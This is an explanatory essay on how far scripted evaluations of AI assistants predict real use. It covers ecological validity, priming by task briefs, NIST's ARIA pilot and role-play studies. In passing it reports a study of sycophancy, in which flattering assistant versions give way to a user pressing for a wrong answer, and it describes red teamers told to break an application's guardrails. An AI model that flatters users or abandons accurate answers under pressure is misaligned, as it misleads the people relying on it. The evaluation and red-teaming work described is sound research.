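# How Well Scripted Scenarios Predict Real Use of AI Assistants

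## What a scripted evaluation is, and what ecological validity means

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Companies and researchers often use scripted evaluations to find out how people fare with one. The evaluators write a situation, recruit people to act in it, and record their exchanges with the assistant. They then use the results as evidence about everyday use, where people turn to an assistant on their own with real problems. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether this kind of inference is sound. Their debate has produced some useful distinctions, but it has also badly muddled the meaning of the term "ecological validity".

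In an invented example, Dana, a homeowner, joins a study through a website that pays people to take part in research. She reads: "You are Sam, 24, and you have just moved out of a rented flat. The landlord is keeping your £900 deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The stain was there when you moved in, and you have a dated photo of it. Use the assistant to find out what you can do." She chats with the assistant for ten minutes, then answers three questions about whether the landlord may deduct money for the stain, who settles the dispute if he won't return the deposit, and what evidence Sam should send. She gets two right according to a housing lawyer's answer key, and the evaluators average her score with those of 299 other people.

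The text on Dana's screen is the scenario, the situation she has to act in, including the goal and the facts (the sum, the stain, the photo). Sam is a persona, a description of someone else whom the evaluators ask Dana to play. Some evaluations have no persona and let participants imagine themselves in the situation; in medical studies, participants often play patients. The exercise is a staged task because the evaluators chose its materials and its ending, whereas a real tenant would bring their own problem. The task also has a setting (a browser tab, a time limit, a fee) and ends with a measure, here the three questions and the lawyer's key.

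Any of these parts can make Dana behave differently from a real tenant. A tenant might never mention the photo, because nobody has told him it matters. He might be furious, ask for a threatening letter and never ask a question that the key covers. He might give up after one reply, or come back on three evenings.

### Why evaluators write a script at all

When everyone gets Sam's deposit problem and chance decides who talks to which assistant, evaluators can attribute a gap larger than chance would produce to the assistants. If 300 people each brought their own problem, the gap could come from the problems instead. The script also supplies a right answer. A lawyer who reads a real conversation afterwards often cannot tell whether the advice was sound, because that depends on facts the tenant never mentioned, such as terms of the lease.

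Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to happen. An evaluator who wants to know what an assistant does for someone with a suspected gas leak might find only a handful of cases in months of ordinary conversations. It would also be wrong to watch a person in danger get a bad answer from a version under test. In a scripted evaluation, a participant plays that person, so a bad answer does them no harm.

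Privacy is another reason to stage scenarios. JoVE's teaching video *Mundane Realism in Lab Experiments* gives voting as an example. Researchers cannot enter the booth to see what sways people, so they build something like it. Conversations with assistants can be just as private. Companies hold records of them, but de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) note in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that these records rarely become public, partly to protect customers and partly because they are worth money. They also point out that nobody can observe how people use a system before it exists, so anyone who wants evidence before release has to stage something.

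These good reasons explain why scripted evaluations will remain in use, but none of them ensures that Dana's score applies to tenants.

### Two kinds of validity

External validity is the broader concept of whether a finding holds for people, places, tasks or times other than those studied. Ecological validity is the degree to which a finding holds in the naturally occurring situations it is supposed to inform, and de Vries and colleagues also treat it as a special case of external validity. If a second team ran the scenario about Sam's deposit with students in another country and got the same scores, that would be evidence of external validity. It would provide little evidence of ecological validity, because those students would be acting too. Testing ecological validity would require studying tenants with deposits at stake.

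The usual sense of "ecological validity" today is not the original one. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, introduced the term in the 1940s with a much more exact meaning. As Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, he meant a correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a state of the world that the cue helps to predict. For example, a banana's colour has high ecological validity as a sign of ripeness, while the sticker on it has almost none.

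The old sense is still useful. Suppose that people judge an assistant's answers partly by how confident they sound. If confident answers are mostly right in everyday use, relying on that cue is sensible. But if evaluators fill a study with questions that the assistant gets confidently wrong, they break the correlation, and participants who still trust a confident tone will look gullible, even though the same habit works well in everyday use. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, connects the two senses in this way. He credits the psychologist Martin Orne with extending the term to cover generalization beyond the laboratory, and defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

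### Representative design

Brunswik used the term "representative design" for what most people now mean by ecological validity. Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design* that researchers may generalize only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule to people but not to circumstances, which Brunswik called a double standard. In Hammond's example, researchers studying how well people judge character would recruit 50 to several hundred judges, show them all the same person, and then report how accurately people judge others. One prominent study of how an examiner affects people's answers used a large sample of respondents but only two examiners.

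An evaluation with 300 participants and four scenarios also samples many people but few problems. Suppose tenants' problems vary in difficulty, so the share of people who get good advice has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across problems. With four problems drawn at random, the choice of problems alone produces a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points. Recruiting 3,000 participants instead of 300 would not reduce this error, but using 36 problems would reduce it to 2.5 points. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that the problems are a random sample of those tenants have. Evaluators who invent their four scenarios have no such sample, so they can't calculate the error with this or any other formula.

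Hammond reports two objections from experimental psychologists. The first is that sampling situations is impractical. Hammond thought technology was already solving this problem, since researchers could replay recorded radar images to weather forecasters and so test them on the material they use at work. The equivalent for AI assistants is a record of real conversations. The second objection is that experimenters don't want to generalize beyond the experiment at all, and Hammond admits to an impasse on this point.

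### What Bronfenbrenner changed

By the 1970s the meaning of "ecological validity" had drifted. In *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, the developmental psychologist Bronfenbrenner (1977) found no accepted definition, only a common assumption that a study is ecologically valid if it takes place in a natural setting and involves everyday objects and activities. He rejected this assumption, even though he thought that much of his field studied "the strange behavior of children in strange situations with strange adults". He argued that the right setting depends on the research question. For example, a laboratory is a better place than the home to study how a small child and its mother behave in an unfamiliar place.

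Bronfenbrenner defined a study as ecologically valid to the extent that the environment, as participants experience it, has the properties the investigator assumes it has. The evaluators assume that Dana is experiencing a quarrel over £900. If she experiences ten minutes of paid reading comprehension instead, the study fails by this definition, however lifelike the chat window. This definition is narrower than today's because it concerns the study and not the world outside it, but it includes the participant's experience, which the usual sense leaves out. Scripted evaluations are especially vulnerable to this kind of failure because so much of the scenario exists only in the participant's imagination.

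Bronfenbrenner wanted researchers to check whether a laboratory result represents behaviour in another setting by comparing it with similar activity there, and to look beyond the averages. His article cites research on infants who smiled at, reached for and babbled to their fathers more than their mothers at home, but favoured their mothers in the laboratory. An evaluation of assistants could go wrong in the same way, producing a believable average score but ranking the wrong assistant first.

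### The trouble with "real world"

Holleman and colleagues think that the term has since become close to useless. Researchers use the "real world" as a standard but seldom specify what it includes, so anyone can accuse nearly any experiment of falling short. The complaint is old. In 1899 the psychologist Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not behave naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not named anything concretely wrong with the situations he called unnatural. In *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025) examined 118 engineering and computing papers with the term in the title or abstract. Of these, 37% never used it in the body of the paper, and another 31% used it there without defining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more accepting of words changing their meaning, but it also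 describes researchers who use this term to tick a box in their own work or to attack other people's.

Holleman and colleagues propose that researchers name the specific context they are studying instead of appealing to the real world. Their field is social attention, meaning where people look when others are around, and they suggest describing cake-baking attention, waiting-room attention and garage-sale attention before saying anything about attention in everyday life as a whole. Similarly, "Dana's score predicts real use" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "Dana's score predicts how often private tenants in England, with a live dispute over a deposit, typing on their own phones in their own time, come away knowing who settles it." Specifying the people, the task and the setting also makes the mismatches easy to see, since Dana is not a tenant, has nothing at stake, and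 was given her facts ready-made. Evidence is then needed to tell which of those mismatches changes the result.

### Looking like life and feeling like it

One way to try to close the gap is to make the study's conditions more like those that participants meet every day. Researchers call this likeness mundane realism. A study has experimental realism, a different property, when participants are absorbed in what they are doing and take it seriously.

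Stanley Milgram's obedience study is the standard example of a situation that participants took for real even though it hardly resembled daily life. An experimenter ordered them to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* observes that few people are ever ordered by an authority to hurt someone. Participants believed the situation was real because the researchers deceived them. According to the reference entry *Realism, Experimental*, most accepted the deception as necessary once the researchers had explained it.

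In the reverse case, an evaluator asks Dana to plan a weekend in Lisbon that she will never take, using her own phone and the usual app at her kitchen table. The setup looks realistic, but she types one line, accepts the first itinerary and does not check that the hotel exists, because she won't be staying there. If the evaluator were counting how often people verify an assistant's claims, the figure would be very low, mostly because the trip isn't real.

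Absorbing participants is not quite enough either. A prize for the fastest correct answer would absorb them, but it would also put them in a hurry that few tenants share. Psychological realism matters here, which Pinson and colleagues define as the similarity between the mental states and processes that a task brings out and those of comparable tasks outside the study. The textbook chapter *Experimentation and Validity* gives the example of students who judge colours on a computer screen. The task looks nothing like shopping in a supermarket, but it may engage the same mental process as choosing a box of cereal. *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (Berkowitz and Donnerstein, 1982) makes a similar argument about experiments on aggression. It holds that the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions affects whether results generalize, and that the setting's surface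 likeness to life does not.

Evaluators can build any kind of realism into a method, but they still have to find out whether the results are valid. Pinson and colleagues say it is false to assume that more realism guarantees more validity. Showing that validity has improved requires comparing results with data from outside the laboratory, which they concede are often unavailable.

### When artificiality does no harm

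The best-known answer to this worry is the psychologist Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), which argues that many experimenters are not trying to predict life from the laboratory, so critics are wrong to fault them for failing at it. Experimenters may want to learn whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. They may also show how strong an effect is by producing it under conditions that should have prevented it, or create conditions that exist nowhere else.

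Much research on assistants fits this description. If one participant reads a correct answer about Sam's deposit and comes away believing the opposite, that shows a correct answer can mislead, even though Sam is fictional. A theory that people stop reading once an answer sounds friendly predicts that participants given friendlier answers will miss a warning in the last line more often. If they don't, that is evidence against the theory. When participants copy a wrong answer even though evaluators warned them about errors and paid them for accuracy, the artificial setting makes the finding more worrying, because people at home get neither the warning nor the money.

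The defence does not cover claims about what does happen and how often, such as "seven in ten users get sound advice" or "people are better off with this assistant than without it". The Norton text calls external validity critical for research meant to bear directly on events outside the study. In *Unjustified generalization*, Inbar (2020) argues that researchers forgot this when studying stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Leading researchers in the field told the US Supreme Court that test scores and grades often underestimate the ability of some minority students. Inbar objects that laboratory demonstrations, however robust, show that the effect is not zero under the conditions of the experiment, but cannot by themselves explain achievement gaps outside it. Similarly, a study in which participants trust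 an assistant too much cannot by itself explain the mistakes that users make at work.

Even a claim about what can happen is limited to the script's conditions. Dana's success shows that a person can get the right answer when the date, the sum and the photo are in front of her, but not that a tenant who has no idea the photo matters can do the same.

Mook's argument gives the least support to claims that something does not happen, which safety evaluations often have to make. If none of 300 participants acts on a dangerous piece of advice, the true rate among such participants in that scenario could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 people would act on the advice in a million similar conversations, assuming users behave as the participants did.

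## How the wording of a task shapes what people type

Dana's first message to the assistant will probably mention the sum, the stain and the photo, because she has just read about them. A real tenant would first have to realise he had a question, then work out which facts mattered and find words for them. Evaluations differ greatly in how much of this work the evaluators do for the participant.

### Five degrees of scripting

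The table orders versions of the deposit task from the most scripted to the least.

| What the evaluators fix | The deposit task | What they gain | What the participant no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Dana pastes in a question they wrote | Every assistant gets identical input | Anything except read the reply |
| A goal with listed facts | Sam's story, with the sum, the stain and the photo | One answer key for everybody | Notice the problem and pick out the facts that matter |
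| A simulated work task | "You have moved out, and your landlord is keeping money you think is yours. Find out where you stand." | Comparable conversations in people's own words | Notice the problem |
| A theme | "Suppose you have a question about renting. Use the assistant to answer it." | Variety within one subject | Choose the subject, and decide that an assistant is the place to ask |
| Nothing (free use) | Dana asks about whatever she likes | Behaviour closest to everyday use | Nothing, though she may know that someone will read it |

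Noticing a need and putting it into words are the hardest parts of real use to restore once a script has removed them. Suppose one assistant asks early on whether the tenant has any evidence of the flat's condition, and another goes straight to general advice. If a real tenant has forgotten about his photo, that question could decide the dispute. In the scripted version, Dana mentions the photo in her first message, so the question makes no difference. The two assistants then get similar scores, and the evaluators miss a difference that matters to tenants.

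With a looser script, participants no longer all work on the same problem, and their results can't be graded against a single answer key. How much to script therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator testing whether an assistant understands the legal weight of a dated photo should include the photo in the brief. If the goal is to learn whether tenants get good advice, the evaluator should leave the photo out, or at least also run the test without it.

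### Borlund's simulated work tasks

Researchers who test search engines faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. Giving everyone the same query taught them nothing about how people search, but letting everyone search for something of their own made the results hard to compare. In the late 1990s, the information scientist Pia Borlund developed the simulated work task as a compromise.

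The scenario's main part is a short cover story that explains why a person needs information, their surroundings and the problem they have to solve. Participants can also use the story to judge the results, by asking whether a document would help someone in that position. Evaluators may add what Borlund called an indicative request, an example of the kind of thing to look for. In one of her tasks, participants imagine that they are about to graduate and want a job in industry. The indicative request suggests looking for future employment trends, such as areas of growth and decline. Participants choose their own search terms and decide when they have found enough.

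Borlund advised tailoring the story to the people taking part. They should recognise the situation, identify with it and find the topic interesting, and the story should give them enough context to imagine the rest. A story about graduate job-hunting suits students but would mean little to a retired plumber. By this standard, the deposit task is a poor choice for Dana, who owns her home. In a dispute with a builder over an unfinished kitchen, she would need the same kind of help and could fill in the details from her own experience.

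Borlund also recommended that each participant bring a real need of their own to the same session, which gives evaluators a simple check on the invented tasks. If people write two careful paragraphs about the invented dispute and six words about their own need, the evaluators know that the invented task is producing unusual behaviour. In 2016, Borlund reviewed 67 publications that used her method and found that researchers had often failed to tailor the tasks or include participants' own needs.

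Even in a well-made simulated work task, participants read the task's wording just before they have to choose their own. The indicative request is the riskiest part because a participant in a hurry can type it in.

### How words get from the brief into the conversation

Priming is the influence of a scenario's wording on what participants say or do. Some of the clearest examples come from MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and the like. Researchers published it in 2018 for building and testing booking systems. One person played a customer following a brief, and another played the system.

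De Vries and colleagues reprint a brief that opens with "You are looking for a place to dine" and adds that the restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south". The participant typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." De Vries and colleagues think most people would have typed "Chinese restaurant" or "Chinese food". In a hotel conversation, the participant asked for somewhere with "cheap price range it should be in a type of hotel", copying the clumsy grammar of a software-generated brief almost word for word.

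The hotel brief also controlled how the conversation could go. The customer had to ask for a booking for six people and three nights from Tuesday and, if that failed, try two nights. The first booking failed, so the person playing the system suggested another day or a shorter stay. The customer asked for "only 2 nights", and the booking went through. In MultiWOZ a search for the right hotel or restaurant never takes more than two attempts, because the brief always supplies an alternative that works. Customers also finish each reservation before they start the next, so nobody changes restaurant after seeing the train times. An assistant could do very well on such conversations and still do very badly with a family that rejects four hotels and then decides to travel in June.

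The brief for that conversation required both free parking and free wifi. The customer asked about the parking but booked without ever mentioning the wifi. A guest who needed wifi to work from the room would probably have asked about it.

A sample question can prime people even when they are told to explore freely. For CoSQL, a set of conversations about databases, researchers asked participants to explore a database freely but also showed them a sample question. One participant was shown a question about the earliest date of any insurance claim. This person asked what days the claims were made, then when the earliest was made, then what day of the week that was. De Vries and colleagues found that participants often stayed close to the sample question in this way instead of following their curiosity.

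### A simple measure of copying

Evaluators can estimate how much participants copy by splitting the first message into pairs of neighbouring words and counting how many pairs also occur in the brief:

copying = (word pairs in the first message that also occur in the brief) ÷ (all word pairs in the first message)

The restaurant message has 13 words and therefore 12 pairs of adjacent words. Five of these are in the brief: "a place", "place to", "to dine", "in the" and "the south". The score is 5/12, or 42%. "Serves chinese" does not count because the brief has "serve". The opening message of the hotel conversation scores higher, at 55%, with 11 of its 20 pairs in the brief.

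The measure is unreliable for very short messages. "Chinese food", one of the natural requests that de Vries and colleagues suggest, scores 100% because its only word pair is in the brief, while "Chinese restaurant" scores zero. Common pairs such as "in the" also appear whether or not anyone is copying. A raw percentage is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of whether people copied the brief.

A better design uses two briefs that describe the same need in different words and randomly assigns half of the participants to each. The evaluators then score every first message for its overlap with the wording of brief A. Suppose readers of A average 40% and readers of B average 15%. The 15% comes from the subject and from ordinary English, and the remaining 25 points are the effect of A's wording. If one group also gets more useful help from the assistant, the wording has affected the result as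 well as what people type.

Comparing word pairs cannot detect content that someone has copied from the brief but reworded. Someone who retells Sam's story entirely in her own words but includes the sum, the stain and the photo, in that order, has still taken her facts from the brief. Measuring the share of the listed facts that appear in the first message would detect this. A share near 100% would be suspicious, since people with a problem of their own rarely set out all the relevant facts at once.

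### An ideal procedure and five departures from it

De Vries and colleagues treat scripts and priming as one of five common ways in which research on language interfaces departs from an ideal procedure. The ideal has four steps:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from using ordinary language to do a particular task, and for whom it would work better than the tools they already have.
2. Collect conversations in which these people do the task with a "Wizard of Oz" system, where a hidden person does the work of the machine that nobody has built yet.
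3. Train a model on the conversations.
4. Have people from the same group use the finished system, and measure how satisfied they are compared with a rival system or a traditional interface.

Evaluators can skip the two middle steps if the assistant is already on the market. The first and last steps still apply, and a scripted evaluation can easily fail both.

One departure from real use is to generate the users' language by computer. In one such set of restaurant bookings, the simulated customer changes the number of diners, then the city from Rome to Bombay, then the cuisine, then the price, using nearly the same sentence each time. Another is to invent a task that nobody has, such as a game in which the user finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. A third is to collect the data from people who would never need the system, as when sighted people wrote the questions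 for a project partly inspired by the needs of blind people. A fourth is to use scripts and priming. The last is to allow only one question, although people tend to ask a series of them. In one small set of conversations with a database that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36% of the questions made sense only in light of what came before.

Their list of five departures helps readers of assistant evaluations because a study can avoid four of them and still make the fifth. For example, collections of real search queries come from people with real needs and no script, but they contain isolated queries rather than conversations.

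De Vries and colleagues also object to a scoring method that suits fixed prompts, in which evaluators give a system the start of a recorded conversation and grade only its next reply. If the system would have made a mistake three turns earlier, the user's later lines no longer fit, and the score doesn't measure whether the system would have recovered. They conclude that only people talking to the system can test this. Because natural data are expensive, they suggest starting with a small amount for evaluation, even if developers keep training on artificial data.

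### NIST's pilot: three wordings for the same tasks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried several degrees of scripting side by side in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal, and planning a trip (which NIST called Pathfinder).

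Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that the scenarios stand in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for instance, represents dangerous information that an assistant should withhold. They planned to test each application in three ways. They would use fixed prompts to check whether it did what its makers claimed. Red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, would show how many failures they could produce and under what conditions. Field testing would show how often people come across helpful or harmful information in regular use.

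The wordings, which NIST (2025) published with the results, differ as much as the purposes. The fixed prompts for the trip planner concern a weekend journey by public transport from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, with follow-ups about three friends, a wheelchair and the price of an Uber. The meal prompts repeatedly mention hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Successive prompts require the recipe to suit a vegetarian, a $50 budget, eight people, a nut allergy, someone who likes food "the more raw, the better" and someone with coeliac disease. The last prompt complains that the ingredients include no cheese, which makes no sense if the application has just suggested a cheeseburger. De Vries and colleagues found the same fault in recorded conversations.

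The red teamers chose their own words, but their instructions told them to "break" the application's guardrails. The instructions also included ideas, such as getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. People who want to misuse an assistant might write like this, but people planning a holiday don't.

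Field testers received briefs that set a theme but let them choose the series, diet or destination. The briefs began "Suppose you want to", followed by the task. Testers could continue until they felt they had the information they needed. They learned from the slides in NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* that NIST would log their conversations and that they should interact as they normally would.

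These briefs still supply some of what users would otherwise have to think of themselves. The meal brief mentions dietary restrictions that the tester will "share with the application". At home, a cook with a nut allergy may forget to mention it, and the recipe could then do harm. The briefs also list things a tester might want, such as grocery lists or recommended sights, so the variety of requests comes partly from NIST. The word "suppose" allows people with no trip in mind to take part, but the questionnaire later asks how likely they are to take the recommended trip, which is an odd question for someone with no plans to travel.

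NIST scored the conversations from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published example results for three applications. Trained annotators labelled all the conversations, but the red-team and field scores also include the testers' own ratings and more annotator items. The table therefore adds a recalculated score, the average of the five annotator items that all three kinds of test share. Each application did a different task, so scores can be compared only within a row.

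| Application | Score | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trip) | Published | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| | Shared items only | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B (television) | Published | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| | Shared items only | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C (meal) | Published | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| | Shared items only | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The trip planner looked much safer with fixed prompts than with field testers, while the meal planner looked much riskier. Both differences remain after the recalculation. Because the error runs in opposite directions for the two applications, no single constant can convert fixed-prompt scores into field scores.

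The prompts suggest an explanation, though the pilot cannot confirm it. The trip questions cover one well-documented journey between two places in Maryland, while field testers could ask about anywhere. The meal questions combine several awkward requirements, while an ordinary cook has perhaps one or two. Each set also covers a single situation, so one unlucky choice in writing it affects the whole score. NIST reported these scores without margins of error and says it still has to develop ways to measure uncertainty.

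The television application differs. Its published scores are 2.29 and 4.29, but most of the gap disappears when only the shared items are compared. About half of that reduction comes from removing the testers' own ratings, and the other half from removing annotator items that the fixed-prompt score leaves out. The testers reported no spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0.0 on that question, but the scores for unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying answers were all 5.00. The application may have prevented spoilers by giving testers too little information, which someone who wanted to know about a series would be well placed to notice.

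For all three applications, the overall score equals the highest of the three published scores. This is a cautious way to combine them, but it means the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from eight lines about a barbecue. Anyone who used that score to predict what home cooks would experience would be relying on the most heavily scripted part of the pilot. In an August 2024 version of the plan, NIST gave the fixed prompts a more modest role, describing them as a control condition for checking whether a model meets its requirements.

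The pilot also included something close to free use, a "Free Play" session before each scenario in which field testers could choose any topic. Researchers can therefore compare what the same person types with and without a brief, as Borlund recommended. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot report with an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of ARIA-style evaluations in general.

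### When the rules forbid the obvious request

Evaluators also shape what people type by ruling things out. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain studied sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users and flatter them. They made four versions of one model by varying its hidden instructions. One put accuracy first, two were flattering to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

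In the writing part, 198 people did two email-writing tasks adapted from practice material for the TOEFL, an English exam. In one they complained to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and in the other they asked a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. The brief listed three things each email had to do. For example, the email about the neighbours had to describe what the writer had already done about them, so participants had to invent this. They wrote a first draft alone, with pasting disabled, and then had to get feedback from the assistant at least twice. The researchers told them not to ask it to write or rewrite the email, and instructed the assistant to refuse if they did.

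The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality between the four versions. But people who worked with the accuracy-first version added more words, about 15 on average compared with 7 for the mildly flattering one. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy for some participants to show a difference in quality, and 64% had rated their own English as advanced.

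The rule makes sense because without it, many participants might have handed in the model's prose, and the grades would have measured the model's writing instead of people's response to feedback. But it also rules out the request that someone with the wrong headphones might well make first, which is for the assistant to write the email. The work that follows is excluded too, such as checking that the draft gets the delivery date right or removing a threat the customer never meant to make. Flattery could do harm at that stage if the assistant turns an unreasonable demand into a polished letter without objecting. The finding of no detectable difference applies to people who have to revise their own drafts. Extending it to everyday email would require another group who could ask for whatever they wanted.

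Wording also complicates the paper's main result, that the most accurate version was not the one people liked best, because the study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. In tests without participants, where a scripted challenger kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. For approval, 200 other people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether users would prefer less accurate answers.

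In those discussions, software checked every message before passing it on and rejected any "I agree" that came without a reason. Participants who would otherwise have just agreed had to give a reason, which an assistant instructed to point out bad reasoning could then criticize. This may have made the accuracy-first version seem less respectful than it would to people who could answer as briefly as they liked.

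## Asking people to play someone else

When Dana plays Sam, she takes on a character as well as a problem. She has to decide what he would know and how much he would care whenever the brief doesn't specify. Security researchers have measured how playing a character affects people's behaviour, and the interpretation of a much-cited medical trial of chatbots depends on that effect.

### What a persona supplies and what it leaves out

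A persona usually includes some biography (Sam's age), circumstances (the recent move) and facts (the £900, the photo). Some evaluators add a temperament, for instance by telling participants that their character worries about security.

A brief can't give people the body or all the memories of the person they are playing. If an assistant asks whether a headache gets worse when bending forward, someone with the headache can bend forward and find out. Someone playing the patient has to guess, say they don't know, or ignore the question. Similarly, if the assistant asks Dana whether Sam signed an inventory when he moved in, Dana can't search old emails as a real tenant could. If Dana makes up a signed inventory, the assistant may give good advice about a case that the lawyer's answer key doesn't cover. Trained patient actors learn answers to likely questions in advance, but people recruited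 online get a few paragraphs and no rehearsal.

People playing a role also face no real consequences, and real problems last longer than Dana's ten-minute scenario. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients who kept diaries went back to language models after treatment, for instance to decide whether they needed another appointment.

Acting is easier in one respect, because the brief already describes the problem. A person with chest pain has to decide whether to call it stabbing or tight, while a participant reads "stabbing" in the brief. So role-play could make people do better or worse than real users.

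### Demand characteristics

Besides the role written for her, Dana has the role of research participant. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people who agree to take part in an experiment want to be good subjects, so they work out what the researchers hope to find and, largely without realising it, help them find it. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". They include the recruitment advert, rumours about the research, the room, the experimenter and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change.

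Orne gives examples of how cooperative people are. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in a short experiment replied "Where?" In another trial, his colleague gave people a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Even when told to tear up each finished sheet and start the next, people tended to carry on for several hours, and explained afterwards that it must be an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

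In an evaluation of an assistant, the cues could affect people in different ways. Someone who would have closed the window after one long reply at home may read to the end because that seems to be the job. Someone else may decide that the researchers are looking for the assistant's mistakes and start trying to trick it. Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. Once people know exactly what the experimenter wants, they may do the opposite in an effort to be honest.

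He thought no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, so researchers should measure them. They can ask participants afterwards what they think the experiment was about, and press anyone who says "I don't know" to guess. This takes some discipline, since neither the researcher nor the participant wants it to come out that the participant saw through the study and spoiled the data.

Orne also describes a check that uses people who never do the task. Researchers show them the materials, explain the procedure, and ask them to guess the hypothesis and say how they would have responded. Evaluators could describe Dana's session to 50 such people and ask them to rate an assistant they have never used. If the imagined ratings matched the real ones, the real ones might reflect little more than what people think the evaluators are looking for. Orne describes this kind of check as an approximation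 that falls short of proof.

### Playing a bank customer

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people are less careful when the risk belongs to a character they are playing. The participants were 67 customers of one bank, recruited around Harvard and paid $25 each. Nineteen played a named doctor and used a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor but also read that he had chosen the bank for its security and wanted to protect his passcode. The other 28 used their own accounts.

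Everyone sat alone at a laptop and did five small banking tasks, such as looking up the date of the last statement. During the last three, the researchers made the connection look less and less safe. First they removed the signs of a secure connection from the browser. Then they removed the picture each customer had chosen as proof that the site was genuine, and put a maintenance notice in its place. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning. The table shows how many people entered their password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

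| What the researchers changed | Playing the doctor | Playing the security-minded doctor | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-connection signs missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Role-play and real accounts produced nearly the same results for the first two changes, because hardly anyone was cautious in either case. The results differed only for the conspicuous warning, which made many people stop when they were using their own passwords.

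The paper's abstract states that role-players behaved significantly less securely, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the two role-playing groups combined, 22 of 35 people ignored every warning, compared with 8 of 22 people using their own accounts (P = 0.037). One of the role-playing groups had been asked to play a doctor who cared about security. Leaving that group out makes the comparison cleaner, because neither remaining group had read anything about security, but the difference could then easily be due to chance (P = 0.184). The people playing the security-minded doctor were the least careful of the three groups. The researchers suggest this could be chance, or that the longer description strengthened the effect of playing a role.

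The result also depends heavily on three people who were using their own accounts. They said they had entered their passwords at the final warning, but the software had no record of it, so the researchers left them out. If the software's record was correct, 8 of 25 people with their own accounts ignored the warning (32%), and the effect of role-play looks larger. If the participants were right, 11 of 25 did (44%), and the same statistical test gives a P value of about 0.10.

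Schechter and colleagues are more careful in their discussion. They acknowledge that the cleaner comparison found no statistical difference and say their results should "give pause" to anyone designing a study around role-play. They still think role-play can help compare two security mechanisms under the same scenario. For assistants, that would mean trusting the ranking of two products but not their absolute scores. This only works if acting affects both products equally, and it might not. An assistant that asks many follow-up questions would be affected more by a participant who has no answers to give.

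A few participants also forgot or disregarded their role-play instructions and logged in to their own bank accounts. The researchers still counted them as role-players.

### The dispute over the bank study

People who used their own accounts were still research participants. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Andrew Patrick argued that the study exaggerated how often people ignore warnings in everyday life. The flyer had offered a chance to "help make online banking better", which participants could do only by logging in. They worked through numbered task sheets in a university classroom, with researchers who would not answer questions. Patrick thought they would want to finish the tasks and obey the people in charge. He also thought the gradual increase in danger had encouraged them to continue.

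Patrick also complained about who remained in the study. Three people had refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five more said they had forgotten their login details. He suspected some of the five were making a polite excuse, in which case the study had lost its most cautious people.

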